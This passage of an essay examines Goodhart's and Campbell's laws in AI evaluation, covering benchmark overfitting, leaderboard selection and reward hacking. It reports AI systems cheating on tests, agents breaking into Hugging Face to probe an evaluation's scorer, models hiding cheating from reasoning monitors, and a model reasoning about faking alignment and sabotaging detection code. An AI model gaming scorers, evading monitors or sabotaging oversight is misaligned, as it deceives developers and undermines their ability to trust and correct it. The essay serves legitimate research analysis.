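This is a much cleaner measurement than a judge's opinion, but it shows only that the model departed from the description. A human programmer given a description and a test that contradicts it might suspect that the test is right and the description is out of date. How often models cheat on impossible tasks may also be a poor guide to how often they cheat on tasks they could do honestly.

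Cheating also affects measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A third way of counting them gave 71 hours.

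Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes that the model could not have done it honestly, though it may have cheated because that was quicker. Counting it as a success treats the score as the objective. Leaving such tasks out assumes that the remaining ones are equally hard, but a model may well cheat more on tasks it finds difficult. The highest resulting estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR did not consider the estimates robust. This closely matches Campbell's first prediction, since the indicator became corrupt enough to lose most of its meaning even for experienced evaluators who knew about the corruption.

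### Failures without a motive

Language models can also produce strange results without cheating in this sense. MIRI reports that one of OpenAI's reward models came to give higher scores to texts that mentioned goblins and other mischievous creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, OpenAI used their outputs to train further models, and several models ended up mentioning the creatures excessively. There is no reason to think the models were trying to deceive anyone. Training amplified a quirk in the reward model, as it had amplified length.

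A study of legal reasoning is harder to interpret. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to raise a score based on the length of its reply and the number of citations and legal terms in it. The score did not depend on whether the answer was correct. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no questions from 16 legal tasks, telling it to end each reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

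| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length (words) | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Sahoo and Shenk describe the result as strategic abstention, in which the model sounded more like a lawyer but stopped committing to an answer. They also proved that a policy that never answers is optimal under their score. But the proof assumes that adding an answer line doesn't lower the score, so a long reply that ends with an answer scores just as well. The proof therefore shows that the score doesn't reward committing to an answer, but it doesn't explain why the model stopped doing so.

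The length limit offers a simpler explanation. Replies could have at most 256 tokens, but the score rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. In the second half of training, replies averaged 250 tokens. When a reply reaches the limit, an answer placed at the end is cut off. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet tell whether the model learned not to commit to an answer or ran out of room, and that a test with a higher limit would settle this. The improvement in accuracy among answered questions is based on about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set accuracy fell to one correct answer out of five. The study used one model and one training run.

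The experiment still shows that the score failed. In an early check on the smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training, with no sign of the initial improvement that Gao and colleagues had measured. The researchers' warning score, meant to detect replies that only looked expert, was useless after training because it too depended mainly on length. A check on the form of citations also failed. It passed all 12 case names it examined, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times and looks like a memorized pattern.

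### Do the models reason about the scorer?

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort such failures into four levels. A policy may exaggerate surface features such as length, take hidden shortcuts in its reasoning, exploit the weaknesses of its judge, or alter the files, tests and cameras the judge uses to observe it. They argue that exploitation moves up these levels as models become more capable, and that a capable model comes to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

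The early cases don't fit that order, because blind search produced two behaviours that belong to the highest level, deleting the answer files and placing a hand between a camera and an object. A model's behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that it has reasoned about the scorer, even when it acts differently under test, as Ofria's organisms did.

Language-model agents provide another kind of evidence because they write out their reasoning and message each other when they work together. In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated independently and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. In August it concluded that their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers. If so, the agents were reasoning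 about the scorer itself, which a program that only steers a boat or copies itself cannot do.

Much of this may still be a product of test design. The evaluation at OpenAI asked agents to attack computer systems, so an attack is less surprising there than it would be in an office. Models cannot pass ImpossibleBench honestly. Changes in wording affect how often models cheat, which suggests that some are guessing what the tester wants. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what caused its actions. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can lead it to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

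But Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and asking METR's agents to use only the intended methods did not reduce their cheating. Even if test design caused the behaviour, it may not be limited to tests, because developers train models on tasks with the same kind of automatic scorers. Models may carry any habit that these scorers encourage into ordinary use.

A better experiment would keep the task the same and change only what the model believes about how, or whether, its work will be scored. If the rate of cheating changed with those beliefs, the model would be responding to the scorer. If it didn't, a habit learned in training would be the more likely cause.

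There is fairly good evidence for one part of the adversarial variant, that some agents now exploit a measure because it is the measure. There is much less evidence for the other part, that they have lasting aims of their own, as a police officer who wants promotion does. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes an assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents at AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small operation without human knowledge. This conclusion is tentative, and a possible motive does not show that an agent acted on it. An agent that wants a high score only because training rewarded high scores is still more like the boat than the officer.

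### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that comes close to testing Campbell's second law, which concerns damage to the process being measured. MacDiarmid and colleagues asked whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*).

Researchers gave a pretrained language model information about ways of cheating, in some runs through extra training documents. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as they had expected, and at about the same point in training its results worsened on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning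 about pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for research into detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

After further safety training on ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and making the safety training more varied were both effective. The most informative remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

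Campbell's law seems to cover this case too. The tests were supposed to show whether Anthropic's training was producing a competent programmer, and optimizing for them damaged the model's conduct in areas they didn't measure. The police in Campbell's example also did more than falsify their figures, because they stopped looking for the real burglars.

However, the remedy suggests a different mechanism from Campbell's, in which pressure on the indicator caused the distortions. Telling police officers that they could pad their figures would not have made them go back to solving burglaries. In Anthropic's experiment, permission changed neither the reward for cheating nor the amount of it. It apparently changed what the cheating implied. Training a model to do something that appears forbidden may make it more likely to do other forbidden things, and permission would weaken that effect. The result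 also counts against the idea that skill at exploiting an evaluator is enough to produce wider misbehaviour.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks that allowed them. It also doesn't test Campbell's claim that more use of an indicator brings more corruption. Testing that would require varying the number of tasks that allow cheating, or the weight of their reward, and recording how the misbehaviour changed.

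## Indicators that survived optimization, and whether the laws made predictions

Collections of gaming examples are drawn from cases where something went wrong. A fairer sample would consist of measures that many people tried hard to raise, regardless of the outcome. Benchmarks come close to such a sample. A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of test questions, and researchers may compete on the same questions for years because a record score brings publications, funding and customers.

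### Ten years on the same images

Researchers train and test image classifiers on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. By 2019 they had used the same test images for nearly a decade, often adjusting their designs after seeing the results. This could tune a classifier to quirks of those images, raising its reported accuracy without improving its accuracy on new ones.

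Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets to find out. They took 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and better models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the relation was roughly

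new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7%

so a model that went from 90% to 95% on the old images would go from 79.4% to 87.9% on the new ones.

Sampling error was only about 1 point, so either the models had adapted to the old images or the new images were harder. Adaptation should have built up over the years and hurt the later models most. Recht and colleagues saw the opposite and concluded that the images were harder.

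The slope of 1.69 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model near 100% has fewer points to lose on any harder test. Recht and colleagues also offered a simple model that allows for this. Each classifier has a skill, each image has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them through Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then

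Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − v

with the same v for every classifier. Setting v to 0.45 reproduces the CIFAR-10 results closely:

| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Predicted with v = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 84.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
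| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The newest models show no sign of having adapted more than the oldest. On ImageNet, the same calculation gives a v of 0.31 for AlexNet, an early deep network, and 0.36 for the best model. This difference lowers the best model's score by about 1.5 points. It could be slight overfitting, but a different spread of difficulty in the new images would have the same effect.

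Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test set's difficulty can shift. Paid workers had selected the candidate ImageNet pictures that belonged to a given class. Although all the pictures used had correct labels, average accuracy fell by 12 points when the researchers matched the original set's selection rates and rose by 2 when they used the pictures that workers had selected most often.

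The study cannot exclude adaptation that cost every model about the same amount, as its authors acknowledged.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison. It divides each test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their public score after every submission, but the private score, which decides the winner, stays hidden until the end. Since the two parts are normally equally hard, the difference between the scores measures how much contestants' models have adapted to the public part.

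*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private accuracy was usually within 2 percentage points in either direction and centred on zero. Five competitions had larger gaps. One did not split its data randomly, one drew its data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples.

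Adaptation should be strongest among the submissions with the best public scores. In the four largest accuracy competitions, which had up to 35,247 submissions, the public and private scores of the top tenth differed by at most about 1 point, and in one competition the private scores were higher. But finer statistical tests found more small gaps than chance would produce. Roelofs and colleagues concluded that some mild overfitting had probably occurred, but not enough to mislead anyone about which submissions were good.

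The size of the test set explains much of this. Suppose 1,000 unrelated classifiers all have a true accuracy of 90%. If each is tested on 10,000 examples, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the luckiest classifier will score about 1 point above its true accuracy. With 90 examples, the standard error is 3.2 points and the luckiest will score about 10 points above. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum.

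Some contestants have still overfit the public rankings. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest to detect the Higgs boson in which one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. That team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle competitions, uses the private rankings because its developers found that submissions sometimes overfit the public ones. Such cases don't contradict the broader survey, because a tiny error can move a team several places when the leading scores are close together.

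Kaggle is a less demanding test of Campbell's law than one might expect from the number of submissions, because prizes depended on the private score and contestants had a good reason not to overfit the public one. Researchers working on ImageNet published their scores on the reused test set itself, so it is more impressive that those scores remained a useful indicator.

Both studies also test only whether a score holds up on new examples of the same kind, so neither can show that accuracy on photographs is a good proxy for anything a user of the classifier wants.

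### Little information per attempt

A reused test can fail badly if it reveals enough information. In a competition with 3,600 public examples, each with a yes-or-no answer, a contestant could submit 400 sets of random guesses, reverse every set that scores below 50%, and then take a majority vote on each example. The combined answers would score about 60% on the public examples and 50% on the private ones. The public score rises because each submission's score reveals a little about the public answer key, even though the contestant has learned nothing about the task.

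Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed the Ladder, a leaderboard that reports a new score only if it clearly improves on the contestant's previous best. Under this rule, most of the random submissions would reveal almost nothing. When they applied the method to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle photography contest, the rankings barely changed. But public scores in that contest were, if anything, slightly worse than private ones, so the test shows that the method does little harm but doesn't show that the contest needed it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the method can allow severe overfitting when the sample is small.

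Recht and colleagues suggested that researchers may follow a similar rule unintentionally, by building only on designs that clearly beat the record, or that the models may have been too similar to overfit the test set much. A thousand nearly identical classifiers provide far fewer than a thousand chances of a lucky score. Their data gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

### Predicting the next word

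The loss language models are trained to reduce in pretraining has remained a useful proxy under much more optimization than any image test. Before any training on human preferences, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Developers have worked to lower this loss since before GPT-2 in 2019, using larger models and more text. The resulting models also became better at translation, arithmetic and programming, even without separate training on those tasks.

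One reason is that the loss has no false optimum. For a given source of text it equals

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is fixed, so the loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If a word follows a certain phrase 70% of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.61 nats there, while one that assigns it 90% has a loss of 0.76.

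Fresh data also helps, because memorizing earlier passages is of limited use if most passages are new to the model. The model also can't influence the text on which developers score it, because that text already exists, whereas a policy trained against a reward model writes the replies that the reward model scores.

Prediction loss is close to the goal only if the goal is broad knowledge and skill. A model that predicts web pages well will also predict their mistakes, and Stiennon's large imitation model wrote worse summaries than a small one trained on feedback. Developers avoided that failure by adding other training, and did not use prediction loss to measure helpfulness. The evidence also comes from a trend across successive models, in which size, data and methods all changed together.

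### Choosing the best of 27

Chatbot Arena scores models using users' votes between two anonymous replies. It collects new questions and votes every day, which should make it harder to overfit than a fixed test. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

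Picking the highest-scoring of 27 models is best-of-n sampling, with models in place of replies. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

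In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, replies that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also criticizes Singh and colleagues' simulation, in which selection added as much as 100 points, for using an arbitrary spread of scores. (Their article gives inconsistent results, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.) LMArena estimates that selection adds about 11 points with 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

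Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for choosing a version because it suits the people who vote. LMArena regards any lasting gain as a real improvement in the model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought that the site's policy encourages companies to submit dozens of models and publish the winner, and that an earlier reply from the site had avoided this main point.

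Singh and colleagues tested whether training on Arena data improves a model in general or only on Arena-style questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. They then measured how often it beat a similar Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, and how well it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

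| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-style score doubled while general knowledge stayed about level, so a rise in the score is little evidence of a rise in general knowledge. The measure degraded, with at most a hint of overoptimization. LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a model as its judge and is not the Arena itself. The Arena's questions are also less fresh than they seem, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

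Several of the researchers disclosed that they work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. Their opinion of the policy may affect their recommendations, but it doesn't affect their count of private versions.

### A coding test with its answers online

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a fault and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

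OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests checked for details that the problem description never mentioned. One required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if it gave the function any other name. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore defective. If nobody could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above the record. That limit could explain much of the slowdown.

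The answers had also leaked into training data, because the projects and their repairs are public and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter name that the problem description omitted, and the model recalled the name from the project's release notes.

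Neither problem is clear evidence of Goodhart's law, because both could have arisen without anyone aiming at the score. The faulty tests were there from the start and would have rejected a careful human's solutions. The answers would have entered the training data even of a company that had never heard of the benchmark, although the benchmark's popularity probably put more copies online. OpenAI reported no measurement of optimization pressure, such as choosing training tasks or releasing a particular version because it raised the score.

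Researchers could separate the three causes. They can find faulty tests by asking engineers to check them, as OpenAI did. They can measure leakage by comparing a model's results on old problems with its results on equally hard ones written after its training data ends. If both are accounted for, and models from companies that advertise their scores still do worse on new problems than their old scores suggest, pressure becomes a plausible cause. Agents that cheat on tests would need a separate check, because they can cheat on new problems too.

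OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, so a benchmark can evidently become unreliable without years of competition.

### Too vague to be wrong

It is fair to ask whether Goodhart and Campbell predicted anything, since neither said how much or how soon an indicator would degrade, or which indicators would remain reliable. ImageNet's survival and the Arena's troubles are both consistent with a claim about what "will tend to" happen.

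One defence of Goodhart is that he never claimed that targets always mislead, as *goodhart as epistemologist* points out. Counterexamples therefore don't refute him, but this reading also weakens his remark, because saying that targets tend to mislead without saying how often rules out very little.

A better defence is that the laws predict a direction. Campbell expected an indicator to become more corrupted the more it was used, and Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* says that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. This prediction can be tested, and the CIFAR-10 results count against it for one proxy, since years of additional competition left no visible trace of such effects.

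Experiments and mathematics supplied the details missing from the laws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* warns against optimizing a proxy "too much", and experiments such as Gao's, whose fitted curve passed a test of its advance predictions, measured how much was too much. Mathematical work, including El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results on light-tailed error, identified the exceptions. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the same problem, quotes an earlier remark that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions.

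### Explaining failures afterward

A related complaint is that one can fit the laws to any failure after it has happened. SWE-bench Verified shows how easy this is, and Garrabrant and Manheim's four variants make it easier, because almost any disappointing measure will match at least one of them.

But a label can have testable consequences. If a model leads the Arena through luck in selection, its score should fall as new votes arrive. If it leads because it suits the voters' tastes, its score should hold while its results elsewhere don't improve. Someone who names the cause before the votes come in has made a prediction. Richardson did something similar in 1978 when he said that M1 might become unreliable if the authorities tried to control it, but because he chose not to emphasize M1, he didn't test the forecast.

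People also remember failures better than successes and are unlikely to write about a test that kept working, so a reader of the literature on Goodhart's law could easily think that most proxies fail. Roelofs and colleagues avoided this bias by selecting competitions by size and type before looking at the gaps, and they found no clear case of substantial adaptation.

If failures were rare, the laws would be inaccurate as predictions but could still be useful as warnings. Suppose one in twenty heavily used measures fails, and a failure costs 100 times as much as an independent check. Without checks, the expected loss per measure is five times the cost of a check, so checking is worthwhile if it catches most failures.

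Defenders of the laws can also argue that some measures survived because people expected them to fail and guarded against it. Kaggle, for example, hides part of its test data so that competitors can't win by overfitting to the public score. This argument may well be right, but it is risky because it would count both a measure's survival and its failure as support for the laws. Kaggle could test it by awarding prizes on the public score in some randomly chosen competitions and checking whether the gap between public and private scores grows.

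### Statistics and Wiener

Machine-learning researchers might have reached the same warning without social science, from overfitting, one of the first problems statistics students meet. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten noisy measurements and still swing wildly between them. Adding coefficients keeps reducing the error on the original points, while the error on new points typically falls and then rises. Gao's gold scores show the reverse of this second pattern, rising and then falling.

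Where it applies, the statistical theory is also much better than either law. It gives the size of the effect, as in the calculation with 1,000 classifiers, and shows that collecting more data or trying fewer models reduces it.

Overfitting doesn't explain every case, though. More data cures overfitting because the sample comes to resemble the population it was drawn from. But in Wen's experiment, even unlimited judgments from the evaluators would still have favoured convincing wrong answers. Ordinary overfitting also doesn't involve people changing their behaviour because of the measure, as Campbell's police officers did.

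Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a warning closer to modern concerns fifteen years before Goodhart's paper. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) considers a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier.

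Wiener had some evidence that machines could surprise their makers, since checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of training. He thought the danger was partly that a machine might act faster than anyone could understand what it was doing.

In Wiener's examples, the proxy omits something and harm to the true objective follows, with no need for a dishonest official or a profit-seeking investor. These examples are closer to the boat race and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem than anything in Goodhart's paper. Wiener has the better claim to having first predicted the problem in machines.

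The two later laws add something to Wiener's point. His war game was wrong from the beginning, whereas Goodhart and Campbell were concerned with indicators that had worked. They warned that a good record without pressure is poor evidence of reliability under pressure. An engineer who checks a reward model on ordinary replies and then optimizes against it needs that warning. Statisticians would describe much of this as a change in the distribution of the data, but Campbell also explained that the change tends to happen because people have something to gain. If several fields reached a similar conclusion independently, it is unclear who deserves the credit, but the conclusion is no less likely to be true.

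### Testing a qualitative prediction

A prediction without numbers can still fail a test if researchers set the test's terms beforehand. To test the laws, they would need a rule for choosing measures, such as every benchmark published in a given year with more than 10,000 test items. They would also need a record of the pressure on each measure, perhaps the number of submissions or how often companies cite the score in announcements, and an outside check, such as a hidden set of equally hard questions.

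They would also need measures that nobody had tried to raise, because indicators can go out of date for other reasons. Benchmarks become popular partly because early results on them looked good, and some of those good results will have been luck. The fairest approach is to assign the pressure at random, for example by attaching prizes to half of a group of new tests and leaving the others for research.

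The prediction would be that tests with prizes lose more of their agreement with the hidden questions than tests without prizes, and that larger prizes cause larger losses. The researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss counts as degradation, and remove leaked answers and faulty items before comparing the groups. If 10% of the unrewarded tests and 30% of the rewarded ones degraded, they would need about 60 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both groups degraded at the same rate, Goodhart's prediction would have failed for tests of that kind. To test Campbell's claim about the work itself, the researchers would need to measure another outcome, such as whether the systems that competed for prizes had become worse at tasks outside the test.
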